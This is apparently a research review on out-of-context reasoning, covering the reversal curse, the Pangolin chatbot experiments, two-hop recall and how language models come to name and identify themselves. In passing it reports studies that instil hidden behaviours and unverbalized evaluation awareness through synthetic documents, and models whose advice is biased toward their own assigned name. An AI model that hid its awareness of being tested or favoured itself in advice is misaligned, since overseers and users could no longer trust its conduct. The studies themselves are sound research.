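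*AnthroScore* (2024) measures human-like wording. In the news sentences that describe AI least like a person, typical verbs include "develop", "build" and "introduce". The subject of such a verb is often the maker, as in "Latent introduces Pangolin", and a model could learn from that sentence to recall the name from the maker. But "Pangolin, developed by Latent" uses one of the same verbs with the name first, so the verbs are only weak evidence of order.

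The evidence is better on which systems the news names at all. According to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, only 9.2% of news articles about AI centre on language models. ChatGPT appears in 82.5% of those, Claude in 2.5% and Mistral in 1%. If training text has similar proportions, it may contain a lot about ChatGPT and AI in general but very little about a lesser-known system, whether the name or the description comes first.

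First-person text comes from a different stage of training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts certain phrases in two large pretraining collections, the Pile and Dolma, and in two sets of post-training data. "I am an AI" occurs less than once per billion tokens in both pretraining collections, but 508 times per billion in the example conversations and 758 times per billion in the preference data. "As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile at all. The pretraining collections do contain reports of machines speaking. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "asked the chatbot" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile. Counting fixed phrases misses other wordings, but the differences are large. A model probably reads about AI mostly in the third person during pretraining, and learns to speak as an AI mainly in post-training.

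The order within a whole document also matters, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, so counting sentences would not settle the matter. A system card or news story usually has the system's name in its title or headline, which would make even its description-first sentences work as name-first text. Fiction may be different, since a story can describe what a machine does long before naming it. Both points are inferences from the usual form of such documents.

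Berglund and colleagues point out that other researchers have located every mention of an entity in the pretraining data of two language models, GPT-J and Bloom. They note that such an index could reveal which facts appear in only one direction. Applying the same method to the names of AI systems would directly measure how much of the text about each system puts its name first.

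## Acting on a description when the prompt gives a name

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned a chatbot's description also acts on it. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, without examples of the chatbots' replies. They then gave the models a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether the reply matched that chatbot's description.

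Their usual prompt stated that Pangolin receives the input "What's the weather like?" and ended with "Pangolin:", leaving the model to write the reply. The prompt did not include the word "German". GPT-3 could already do tasks such as answering in German from pretraining, so it mainly had to learn which chatbot performs which task.

### One sentence and 300 versions of it

In Experiment 1a, Berglund and colleagues wrote one sentence about each chatbot and trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of each sentence, for up to five passes through the data. They then tested the model with 100 questions per chatbot. It got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and did better after one pass than after five. The researchers attribute even this gain to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

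Word order does not obviously explain the failure. The example descriptions, such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions", put the name first, which is the order needed when the prompt gives the name. If all the repeated sentences had this form, the right order was not enough to prevent the failure.

For Experiment 1b, they replaced the copies with paraphrases. They wrote five versions of each description by hand and asked ChatGPT to write more, varying the phrasing and style but keeping certain key words, such as "German". They collected 300 per chatbot and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. They also added descriptions of three more chatbots, with 50 examples of each one doing its task, from which a model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour.

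The largest GPT-3 scored 17% when trained on the paraphrases alone and 37% when trained on the demonstrations as well. When trained on the demonstrations without the paraphrases, it did no better than an untrained model.

The original training set was almost entirely chatbot descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the data, accuracy fell only modestly, though real pretraining text would dilute the descriptions far more. They also repeated the experiment with a different set of tasks, and accuracy again rose with model size.

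The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models with paraphrases, demonstrations and the usual prompt:

| Chatbot | Task | 350 million parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 0.0 | 0.7 |
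| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Kakapo | Extract the name from a text | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Narwhal | Classify the sentiment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The largest model failed at Pangolin's task, which the paper uses to introduce the experiment. Quokka's task differs from the others because the correct reply is a phrase from the training text, so the model only has to recall it. Without Quokka, the largest model's average would be about 25%, and the smallest model's would drop from 10% to about 2%, the same as the untrained baseline.

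### Recall was easier than action

Berglund and colleagues tested recall separately, using 50 prompts that did not appear in training. They asked the models to describe what the chatbot does and checked the answers with a keyword search. Given enough data, even the smallest models reached the best possible score. Larger models needed fewer examples both to recall descriptions and to act on them, but size mattered much more for acting on them.

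This may be because the training text contains roughly the words needed to answer a recall question, but no sentence in which "Es ist sonnig" follows "Pangolin". To produce that reply, the model must connect the name to the task without writing the description down, treat the description as an instruction, and carry it out with a skill it learned earlier.

Small models also had trouble with the last of these steps. When Berglund and colleagues put the description into the prompt, after some examples of following other instructions, small models still did worse than large ones. But at every size, accuracy was lower when the model had to recall the description. This gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, than for the one with 6.7 billion, even though the largest model scored better in both conditions.

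Another of their experiments shows that it is much easier to get a model to recall a description than to act on it. They described 60 chatbots in two invented news sources that contradicted each other, and for 40 of them they added evidence of which source was right. When one source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that source's description for 92% of the other 20 chatbots. Early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

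It is unclear how many of the successes in Experiment 1b involved no written recall of the description. Berglund and colleagues inspected ten replies per task and found none that recited the description first. In an informal follow-up, a researcher noticed that davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, sometimes wrote the words "calling code" before giving the number. Once those words were in the context, the model could produce the number using knowledge from pretraining. Counting only replies that went straight to the answer lowered the score from 34% to 17%.

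Adding examples of the expected format to the prompt brought the stricter score back to roughly its old level, so some of the lost replies may have failed only because of their format. The researcher also added more inventive paraphrases, including poems and reports, which greatly improved results on calling codes and raised the German task from 0% to 20%. Adding still more had no further effect. On six new tasks that were unlikely to have examples in pretraining, the model clearly improved on only two. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 instead gave no better results. Scores also varied between 32% and 50% depending on the wording of the prompt, so small differences between prompts are hard to interpret.

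### Does "You are Pangolin" work better?

Berglund and colleagues compared several ways of putting the name in the prompt. The table shows the average accuracy over all seven tasks, after the same training:

| How the prompt presents Pangolin | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Pangolin", with a thinking step | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| A plain mention that Pangolin receives the input | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
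| A question about how Pangolin would respond | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| The name as a label before the reply | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| A call to a Python function named Pangolin | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The largest model did best when the prompt addressed it as Pangolin, but this is weak evidence that the form of address helped. That prompt was also the only one with the same format as the training demonstrations. And it let the model write a thought such as "As a German-speaking model, I must respond in German", which puts the recalled description into the context before the reply begins. The form of address, the format or the room for a thought could each account for the 5-point gap between 0.42 and 0.37. The model with 6.7 billion parameters did 9 points better with the plain mention.

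The rest of the table shows that a model can act on a description even when the prompt doesn't tell it that it is the chatbot. Mentioning Pangolin in the third person was enough, so the results don't settle whether the model identifies with Pangolin or only plays a part. Accuracy was lowest when the name appeared as a function in computer code, a setting unlike the descriptions and the demonstrations.

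The largest model scored lower when the question came after an example of one of the other chatbots acting on its description. Berglund and colleagues had expected the example to show the model what to do, but the score fell from 0.34 to 0.08 with the question about how Pangolin would respond, and from 0.19 to 0.05 with the Python prompt.

### An alias in place of the name

Experiment 1c replaced the name in the prompt with an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". The model learned the aliases from 200 additional documents per chatbot, which connected the aliases to the name but never mentioned the task. To answer correctly, it had to combine what it had learned from two kinds of document. The best model, a Llama with 13 billion parameters, scored 9%.

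Scores stayed close to zero on every task except German. With the prompt that puts a label before the reply, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions in German, and Berglund and colleagues see no explanation for this other than out-of-context reasoning. Yet the largest GPT-3 had scored 0.0 on the same task in Experiment 1b, where the usual prompt contained the name itself. The training data also differed between the two experiments, but the contrast suggests that the wording of a prompt can matter as much as the number of links the model has to follow.

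Later work confirms that models have difficulty joining separately learned facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the models recalled each newly learned fact perfectly and could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning. Without writing it out, they performed at chance. The probability they gave to the right answer was also no better than chance, so there was no sign of even a weak connection between the facts.

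This is less of an obstacle for facts that a model learned in pretraining. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. When the models had to answer immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-hop questions right and 34% of three-hop ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The maker and habits of a well-known assistant appear in many pretraining documents, so a model may be able to connect the assistant to a prompt that mentions only its maker. For an obscure assistant that appears in only a few documents, the 9% is probably the better guide.

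### The order of the words was not controlled

Experiment 1b does not show that name-first text leads to action when the prompt contains the name, because its paraphrases were not all name-first. One of them, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", puts the description first. ChatGPT had instructions to vary the sentences and include the key words, but none about whether the name or the description should come first, and Berglund and colleagues do not report how many sentences had each order.

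The improvement from paraphrasing could have several causes. Varied wording may help a model store a fact in a more usable form, even if every sentence starts with the name. The description-first sentences may also have helped, or they may have been useless for this test, in which case a set of only name-first sentences would have produced more than 17%. Berglund and colleagues leave explaining why paraphrasing helps to future work. In the same passage they mention the reversal curse and suggest shuffling the order of items as data augmentation.

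The alias documents have the same weakness. One begins with a reader who wants an assistant with a 64k context window and then recommends "the Pangolin model from Latent". The context window comes before the name, which is the order needed for the model to learn to go from that alias to the name. The maker, Latent, comes after the name, which is the wrong order for the other alias. The sentence therefore trains a useful link for only one of the two test prompts, and the 9% combines results for both.

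### Later experiments with descriptions

In Experiments 1a to 1c, nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the descriptions. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested descriptions that conflicted with examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused medical questions but helped with broken objects, such as a chair. The training data also included statements, in 200 phrasings, that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations. The system prompt described the model as a chatbot acting as a helpful AI assistant and gave it no name.

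To isolate the effect of the statements, they compared this model, M, with a model D that had seen only the conversations:

effect = s · [log(p_M(advice) / p_M(refusal)) − log(p_D(advice) / p_D(refusal))]

Here s is +1 if the statements recommend giving advice and −1 if they recommend refusing, so a positive effect always means that the model moved towards the statements. The average effect was 0.58 nats (units of the natural logarithm), with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans call this effect very weak and compare it to a rise from 1% to 3% in the probability of giving advice. The formula gives a smaller rise, from 1% to about 1.8%, because 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

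A second experiment tested the influence of model size by having models write profiles of teachers from various countries. In one version, 80% of the European teachers in the example profiles were male and 80% of the African teachers were female, while separate statements gave the opposite pattern for particular countries. The statements had an effect of 0.31 nats on the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 on the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters. Starting from a probability of 20%, a shift of 0.52 nats gives about 30%, whereas a model that treated the statements as true should give around 90%.

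The effect persisted, though it was usually smaller, when the statements avoided the words "male" and "female" or mentioned only a country's cities, so keyword matching can't fully explain it. But these statements also varied in order, with some putting the country first and others the gender, as in "There are scarcely any male teachers present in" a given country. In one test, Meinke and Evans changed the order of name and gender in the profiles the model wrote, but not in the statements it learned from.

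Studies of newer models have moved away from the original test. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused Pangolin and Albatross and added Axolotl, a chatbot that replies in words beginning with vowels. They trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, then trained it for seven rounds on replies with more and more vowel-initial words. They gave a second GPT-4o the same seven rounds without the descriptions. The model trained on the descriptions reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, and the other after seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

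The descriptions apparently made the behaviour easier to learn from examples, as they did in Berglund and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment. But Imran and colleagues could run this test with only one chatbot, and they did not check whether GPT-4o replies in German when the prompt only calls it Pangolin.

Training on descriptions is now a routine research tool. *Social Priors* (2026) reviews work on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many realistic training documents that all assume an invented fact. The fact may concern the world, the trained model's own situation or the behaviour of AI systems in general. *AuditBench* (2026) based its documents on a fictional story in which researchers discover a behaviour in a model named PRISM-4. It used 40,000 documents for each behaviour, compared with Berglund and colleagues' 300 sentences. A second language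 model then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the trained model showed the behaviour in conversation.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the technique on Qwen3.5-27B, with documents designed to make the model include a certain marker in its outputs. The documents elaborate 11 key facts, each in 75 document types with 40 ideas per type. A collection this large almost certainly contains both orders of name and description. Including both is sensible if the aim is to instil a behaviour, but if the training succeeds, we can't tell which order produced the result.

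### What fine-tuning may add to the network

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside the network that lets a model act on facts from its training. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one, though the options were not labeled as risky or safe. Afterwards, it could identify itself as risky or cautious.

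Wang and colleagues restricted the additional weights to a single layer and measured what they added to the model's internal activity. For 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, the additions all pointed along almost the same line. In effect, fine-tuning had added one constant vector, called a steering vector, whatever the text was about. When they trained such a vector directly, it worked at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed. In the model trained to be safe, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

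They suggest that the base model already has a representation of the concept, which it uses for many purposes, and that fine-tuning only has to push the activity towards it. *Generalization or Hallucination?* also argues for a simple mechanism. Based on experiments with five language models, it attributes both sound and false inferences from new facts to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not those concepts are causally linked.

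A constant push cannot explain how a model tells seven chatbots apart, because a push towards German would affect Aardvark's replies as much as Pangolin's. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, which is closer to the case of a named chatbot, the model learned distances and directions from an anonymous "City 12345" to real cities and had to work out which city it was. Adding the vector only where the codename appeared in the text could also produce correct answers. However, for similar codenames that stood for mathematical functions, the learned vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's activity for the real concept and for the codename, which was the obvious candidate. New training runs also produced quite different vectors.

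If a model stores facts about Pangolin in this way, reading the name would make it more likely to write German, but reading German text would not make it more likely to write the name, because the vector takes effect only at the name. Action would then have a directional limit similar to the one on recall. This is an inference from the form of the mechanism, since Wang and colleagues did not test chatbots that a model knows from descriptions, or the reverse direction.

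### A test that would separate order from cue

An experiment could settle much of this by independently varying the order of names and descriptions in the training text and the identity cue in the prompt. The training text would always put the name first for one group of chatbots and the description first for another, with equally varied wording. Each document would have to keep the same order throughout, including in its title. The experimenters would then test each chatbot using prompts with its name, with an alias and with no cue. For every combination, they would measure recall by asking what the chatbot does, and action by grading its replies.

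| Training text | Name in the prompt | Alias in the prompt | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-first | Recall likely, action less so | Both weaker, and dependent on the order of the alias text | Any action is a general change in behaviour |
| Description-first | Recall near zero, action too if it depends on recall | Both near zero | Any action is a general change in behaviour |

These are predictions from the results so far. No published study appears to have crossed the two factors.

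The prompts with no cue would detect the kind of constant push that Wang and colleagues found, which could otherwise be mistaken for a response to the name. For the alias prompts, half of the linking documents should read like "Latent released Pangolin" and half like "Pangolin comes from Latent". The training data should contain no demonstrations of other chatbots, or at least none in the same format as any test prompt, so that familiarity with the format doesn't favor "You are Pangolin".

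The most informative test would train a model on text that puts the description before the name, then give it a prompt containing the name. If the model answered in German but could not state what language Pangolin uses, it would be acting on the description by some means other than verbal recall. A convincing result would require many more than seven chatbots, because the largest GPT-3's scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.0 depending on the task.

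## Who the model takes itself to be: identity in the prompt and in the weights

The chatbot experiments tested whether a model can act on a description of Pangolin, but they did not settle whether the model takes itself to be Pangolin. A model may have any one of three abilities without the others. It can imitate a named system, as an actor plays a part. It can answer "I am Pangolin" when a user asks who it is. It can also apply what it has learned about Pangolin to its own conduct, replying in German because it takes itself to be Pangolin, which replies in German.

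One reader of *Taken out of context* objected that its experiments tested only imitation, since a model can learn about a persona in fine-tuning and then play it without any concept of itself. The reader allowed that this skill might be a precursor of situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues agreed. They had set out to test out-of-context reasoning, and they had asked the same model to emulate several invented chatbots, which would make no sense as a test of whether GPT-3 knows that it is GPT-3. They framed the paper around situational awareness because it motivated the work.

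The difference between these abilities matters when nobody has given the model a role, because a model that can only imitate a system needs the prompt to name that system. A user who gets a German reply may not care which ability produced it.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark from 2024, comes closer to testing whether models apply facts to themselves. It has about 12,000 questions in 17 tasks, and its creators ran it on 19 models. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, one of the benchmark's creators, describes a task called "identity leverage". The prompt might tell AI systems to answer in German and humans to answer in English, and the model has to follow the instruction that applies to it. This was surprisingly hard for many models, although they only had to identify themselves as AIs and did not need a proper name.

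Claude 3.5, the best model at the time, scored 54 on the whole benchmark. Evans estimated a realistic maximum of about 90 and expected the best score to rise by about 10 points a year. Base models generally did much worse than post-trained ones, and including basic facts about the model in the prompt raised scores.

The base version of GPT-4 still did better than Evans had expected. The researchers asked it to describe itself and its situation, using prompts that didn't mention AI. Of its 20 answers, 15 discussed AI, and some identified the speaker as a neural network. Evans doubts that the model knew what it was. He thinks it more likely that the questions resembled those in conversations between humans and AIs, so the model continued the text as that kind of conversation.

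### A speaker without a name

A model can distinguish its own part of a conversation from everyone else's without having a name. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the same text as a message from the assistant, the user or the system, changing only the markers around it. In 13 of 25 models, the internal representation of the assistant version differed from the other two, which resembled each other. Seven of these 13 also recognised the message as their own when asked who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for a message in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the others. No model without this internal difference recognised its own messages.

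Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models. When they gave an assistant message the values that the same text has as a user message, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The edits could also change what a model did in a number-guessing game. In the game, the writer of one message says they have set the number. The model should invite the user to guess if that message is in the assistant's turn, and should guess if it is in the user's turn. In every version of the game that the unedited models could play, at least one edit moved the model towards the predicted role, and none moved it the other way.

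The text in the assistant's turn did not have to be the model's own writing, so these models were relying on the role the conversation assigned. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise ties self-recognition to the Assistant character that post-training shapes, and notes that base models cannot identify their own output the way some post-trained models can. This evidence suggests that "I" refers to whoever fills a role in the conversation, and that being named "Pangolin" is a further fact about them.

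### One fact to recall, or two

The model can get that further fact from the prompt or from its training. If the system prompt reads "You are Pangolin", the model only has to recall what Pangolin does. If the model learned its name in post-training and the prompt doesn't mention it, the task becomes two-hop, because the model has to recall its name and then what Pangolin does.

The models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* failed at such tasks when they had learned both facts in fine-tuning and had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. The researchers invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243,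 the models saw only the separate facts. With 30 wordings of each question, this made 68,580 training examples.

All four models scored at chance on these 243 chains. The researchers tested whether the order of a transformer's layers was the reason. The model runs through its layers once for each token it writes, so it has to look up Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so layer order alone would not explain a complete failure. Training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones did not help. An extra training signal that pushed the model to represent Hay internally while it read the question did not help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

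The researchers suspect that the model fails on two-hop questions because training uses the middle name in two different ways. "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay", while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to continue after reading "Hay". To answer a two-hop question, the model has to use the representation it built for producing the name as if it had just read the name. Wang and Sun propose a similar mismatch as a cause of the reversal curse, so the two failures may be related.

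The models did better, and could sometimes combine the facts, when both were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. The researchers always put the facts in logical order within the document, because they expected the models to learn to predict Showing from Russ only if Showing came later in the text.

Models also had some success when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about people, such as a woman's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language or when it was released. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the pretraining facts about 65% of the time. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered roughly 20%, about a third as many.

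This mixed case is often the closest match to an assistant's identity. Post-training teaches the model that it is X, and pretraining may already have taught it what X does. If fine-tuning has to supply both facts in separate documents, the chance-level result is more relevant, as is the best score of 9% that Berglund and colleagues found when they replaced Pangolin's name with an alias.

Developers can also avoid the second hop. A training conversation in which the assistant replies "I'm Pangolin, and I answer in German" puts the speaker, the name and the trait in one document, in the useful order. A model that reasons in writing can write "I am Pangolin" before it acts, and then it only has to recall what Pangolin does.

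### The direction of "I am Pangolin"

Suppose post-training contains many conversations in which a user asks "Who are you?" and the assistant replies "I am Pangolin". Training on these conversations makes the name more probable after a question about identity. In deployment, the assistant needs the association in this order, from itself to its name.

To treat a text about Pangolin as being about itself, the model must make the connection in the opposite order, from the name to itself. If it later trains on a news story that begins "Pangolin now answers in French", the update mainly changes what it predicts after "Pangolin". The training objective doesn't require it to connect that name to the speaker of the assistant's turn. The model could therefore give its name correctly every time and still store the story as a fact about some other system. To use the story, it would have to recall its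 own name first and then the story's claim about Pangolin.

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A simple test would be to train a model to answer "I am Pangolin" when asked who it is, then ask it "Who is Pangolin?" and see whether it answers "I am". A stronger test would be to train it on new third-person facts about Pangolin, then check whether those facts affect its behaviour when the prompt doesn't include the name.

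The closest evidence concerns AI systems in general. *Who Put the I in AI?* sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small base model, and found 62 in which the speaker called itself an AI, all of them accidental on inspection. Third-person phrases such as "the chatbot replied" occurred in 29% of the continuations from all the base models studied. Most of the first-person statements from those models (74% of 765) came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. Learning to write about machines evidently did not lead these models to speak as machines outside fiction. But nobody had taught them a name, so the result doesn't show what a model that had learned the name Pangolin would write after "I am Pangolin".

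Training on identity could also teach a model something broader than its developer intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) study how models pick up accidental patterns from separate blocks of training data. For example, when a user asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Some feature of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Similarly, a model trained on a block of conversations about identity might learn to name its own maker whenever a user asks who built an AI, even when the question is about a different AI.

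### Text that is older than the name

Developers often choose a model's name after collecting its pretraining text, so that text may contain thousands of articles about the model's predecessors and none that name the model itself. The 20% result depended on real things that were already in the pretraining data, so it applies less well to a new name. A new model may have useful links from the name of its family or maker, but facts about its own version have to come from later training text or the prompt.

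The gap may explain some cases of mistaken identity. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when users reached it through OpenAI's API. We would expect this error if the model's training text covered its predecessors but not itself. Other errors need a different explanation. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's model Wenxin, possibly because Wenxin appears more often in such contexts in Chinese text.

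In their own tests, the same researchers found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. They compared the models' outputs and concluded from the differences that the confused models were not copies of other systems. A model can therefore give another system's name without otherwise writing like that system. The comparison did not test whether the model had adopted any particular trait that its training text attributes to the other system.

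Newer models still make such mistakes when questioned persistently or indirectly. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirectly about their identity, for example by hiding the question in a story or a picture, and followed up when a model avoided answering. They counted a conversation as an error only if the model directly claimed a wrong identity. Error rates ranged from 0% to 82%, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest. Krishna and Jain designed the questions to confuse the models, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors.

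The rate fell from 61% in Kimi-K2.5 to 11% in Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest the developers may have strengthened the newer models' identity training, though they did not test this. They also suspect some models learn the wrong identity through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If those outputs include "I am Y", the new model learns the wrong name in the first person and in the same order it would use to repeat the claim.

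Whether a model is wrong to call itself by a predecessor's name depends partly on what "I" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five answers, including the model's parameters, a single instance and a whole model family. A GPT model that identifies with its family could reasonably treat an article about GPT-3 as about itself, and might then apply outdated facts to its own behaviour.

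A model might also work out a name that its training text never gives it. Evans lists "I'm GPT-6 being trained by OpenAI" among the facts that a model with strong out-of-context reasoning could guess even if its developers left them out. The model would have to extrapolate from a series of names and dates, which is harder than recalling a name. Identifying itself as an AI system is much easier, since people were writing about such systems long before any current model existed.

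### When the prompt contradicts the training

A system prompt can give a model a name that its training did not. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied such cases in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, using a word-pairing task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and writes one of them after each word in a list. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired their own names with good words and their rivals' names with bad ones in 87% to 98% of answers. Through the API, GPT-4o showed no preference.

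Lehr and colleagues attribute the difference to the websites' system prompts, which appear to state the models' identities. Without such a prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered that they were Claude 2.0. But the questions included "Which version of Claude are you?", which makes that mistake more likely.

The researchers then added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true name or its rival's. The table shows how often the model's answers linked its true name, rather than the rival's, to "me" words and to good words. A score of 50% means no preference.

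| Model and rival | "Me", true name in prompt | "Me", rival's name in prompt | Good, true name in prompt | Good, rival's name in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 98.1% | 5.8% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 98.9% | 0.1% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 81.0% | 44.4% | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 76.9% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The models' preferences usually followed the name in the prompt. However, GPT-4o had shown no preference for its own name without a prompt, so its training may not have given it a firm identity to override. Gemini scored near 50% when the prompt called it ChatGPT, which could mean that some of its trained identity remained.

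Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not simply playing a role, because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. This is weak evidence, since a model could play ChatGPT and also fail to be neutral. A model that has read "You are ChatGPT" also only needs to understand the prompt to pair "ChatGPT" with "me". In a separate control, "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, which shows that mentioning the name is not enough.

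The models also favoured "Kingo", an invented system, when the prompt gave them that name, so their preference for the assigned name did not depend on facts about it. With no system prompt, they associated "me" with good words. They seem to have learned a general link between the self and good things, which they then applied to whatever name the prompt supplied.

Preferences between companies are a closer test of whether a model can get from a name to a fact, because the model has to know which company makes the system named in the prompt. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers, compared with 10% when the prompt gave it the competitor's name. The same change reduced its preference for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over Google's, Sundar Pichai, by less, from 38% to 9%. Gemini's preference for Pichai over Altman hardly changed,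 from 96% to 95%.

One would expect a weaker effect if each additional recalled fact makes the chain less reliable. But Lehr and colleagues point out that the executives' fame also influenced the answers, and Gemini's preference for Pichai was already close to the maximum. The task also gave the models both options, so it does not show that they could have named the company or the executive unaided.

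The assigned name also affected the advice the models gave. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When the prompt called the model ChatGPT, it rated the chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When the prompt called the model Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option associated with their assigned name. The assigned identity affected the models' conduct through a preference for themselves, rather than through a habit they had read about.

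The knowledge that the speaker is a language model may be harder to displace with a prompt. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B readily took on human roles but could still correctly say what it was when asked directly. In one case, it said it was a large language model and also an engineer. Such answers became less common when the researchers steered the model's internal activity away from the Assistant character, and in one reply the steered model denied being a language model.

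## What lets a model use a fact in the untrained direction

A model that has read only "Pangolin answers in German" may still be able to name Pangolin from its habit if the developer changes the training data or method, or if the right words are in the context when the model answers.

### Both orders in the training data

The most direct remedy is to state each fact in both orders in the training text, so that the model learns both links. In their experiments, Berglund and colleagues found that it was not enough to paraphrase a fact in the same order or to include other facts in both orders.

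Trillions of tokens are too many to rewrite by hand, so in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the text automatically. They trained models on every document twice, once as written and once backwards. The models still predicted the next token, but in the backward copy they had to predict the beginning of each sentence from its end.

Golovneva and colleagues compared several ways of reversing text. Word reversal turns "Latent AI makes Pangolin" into "Pangolin makes AI Latent", and token reversal does the same with smaller pieces. Random-segment reversal cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks, but not the words inside them. Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find names and keeps their words in order, which gives "Pangolin makes Latent AI". That sentence would be false as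 ordinary English, but they argue that the model can detect from the syntax which way a text runs, and so learns reversed text as if it were a second language.

A test with names made of code words showed why the names have to stay intact. Models given ordinary training got none of the missing reversals right. With word reversal, they got 95.8% right when names had two words and 2.0% when names had five. With entity-preserving reversal, they got 100% right at every length, and they did equally well with random segments when a chunk was long enough to hold a whole name.

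Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities. The table shows how often its reply contained the right answer:

| Fine-tuning | Name-first text, asked for description | Name-first text, asked for name | Description-first text, asked for name | Description-first text, asked for description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 79.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 6.0% |
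| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Only the random-segment method helped much with description-first text, probably because the entity-preserving method scrambles descriptions. Its 70.0% is far above the 5.3% that Lin and colleagues got with blank-infilling on similar text, though the models and scoring differed.

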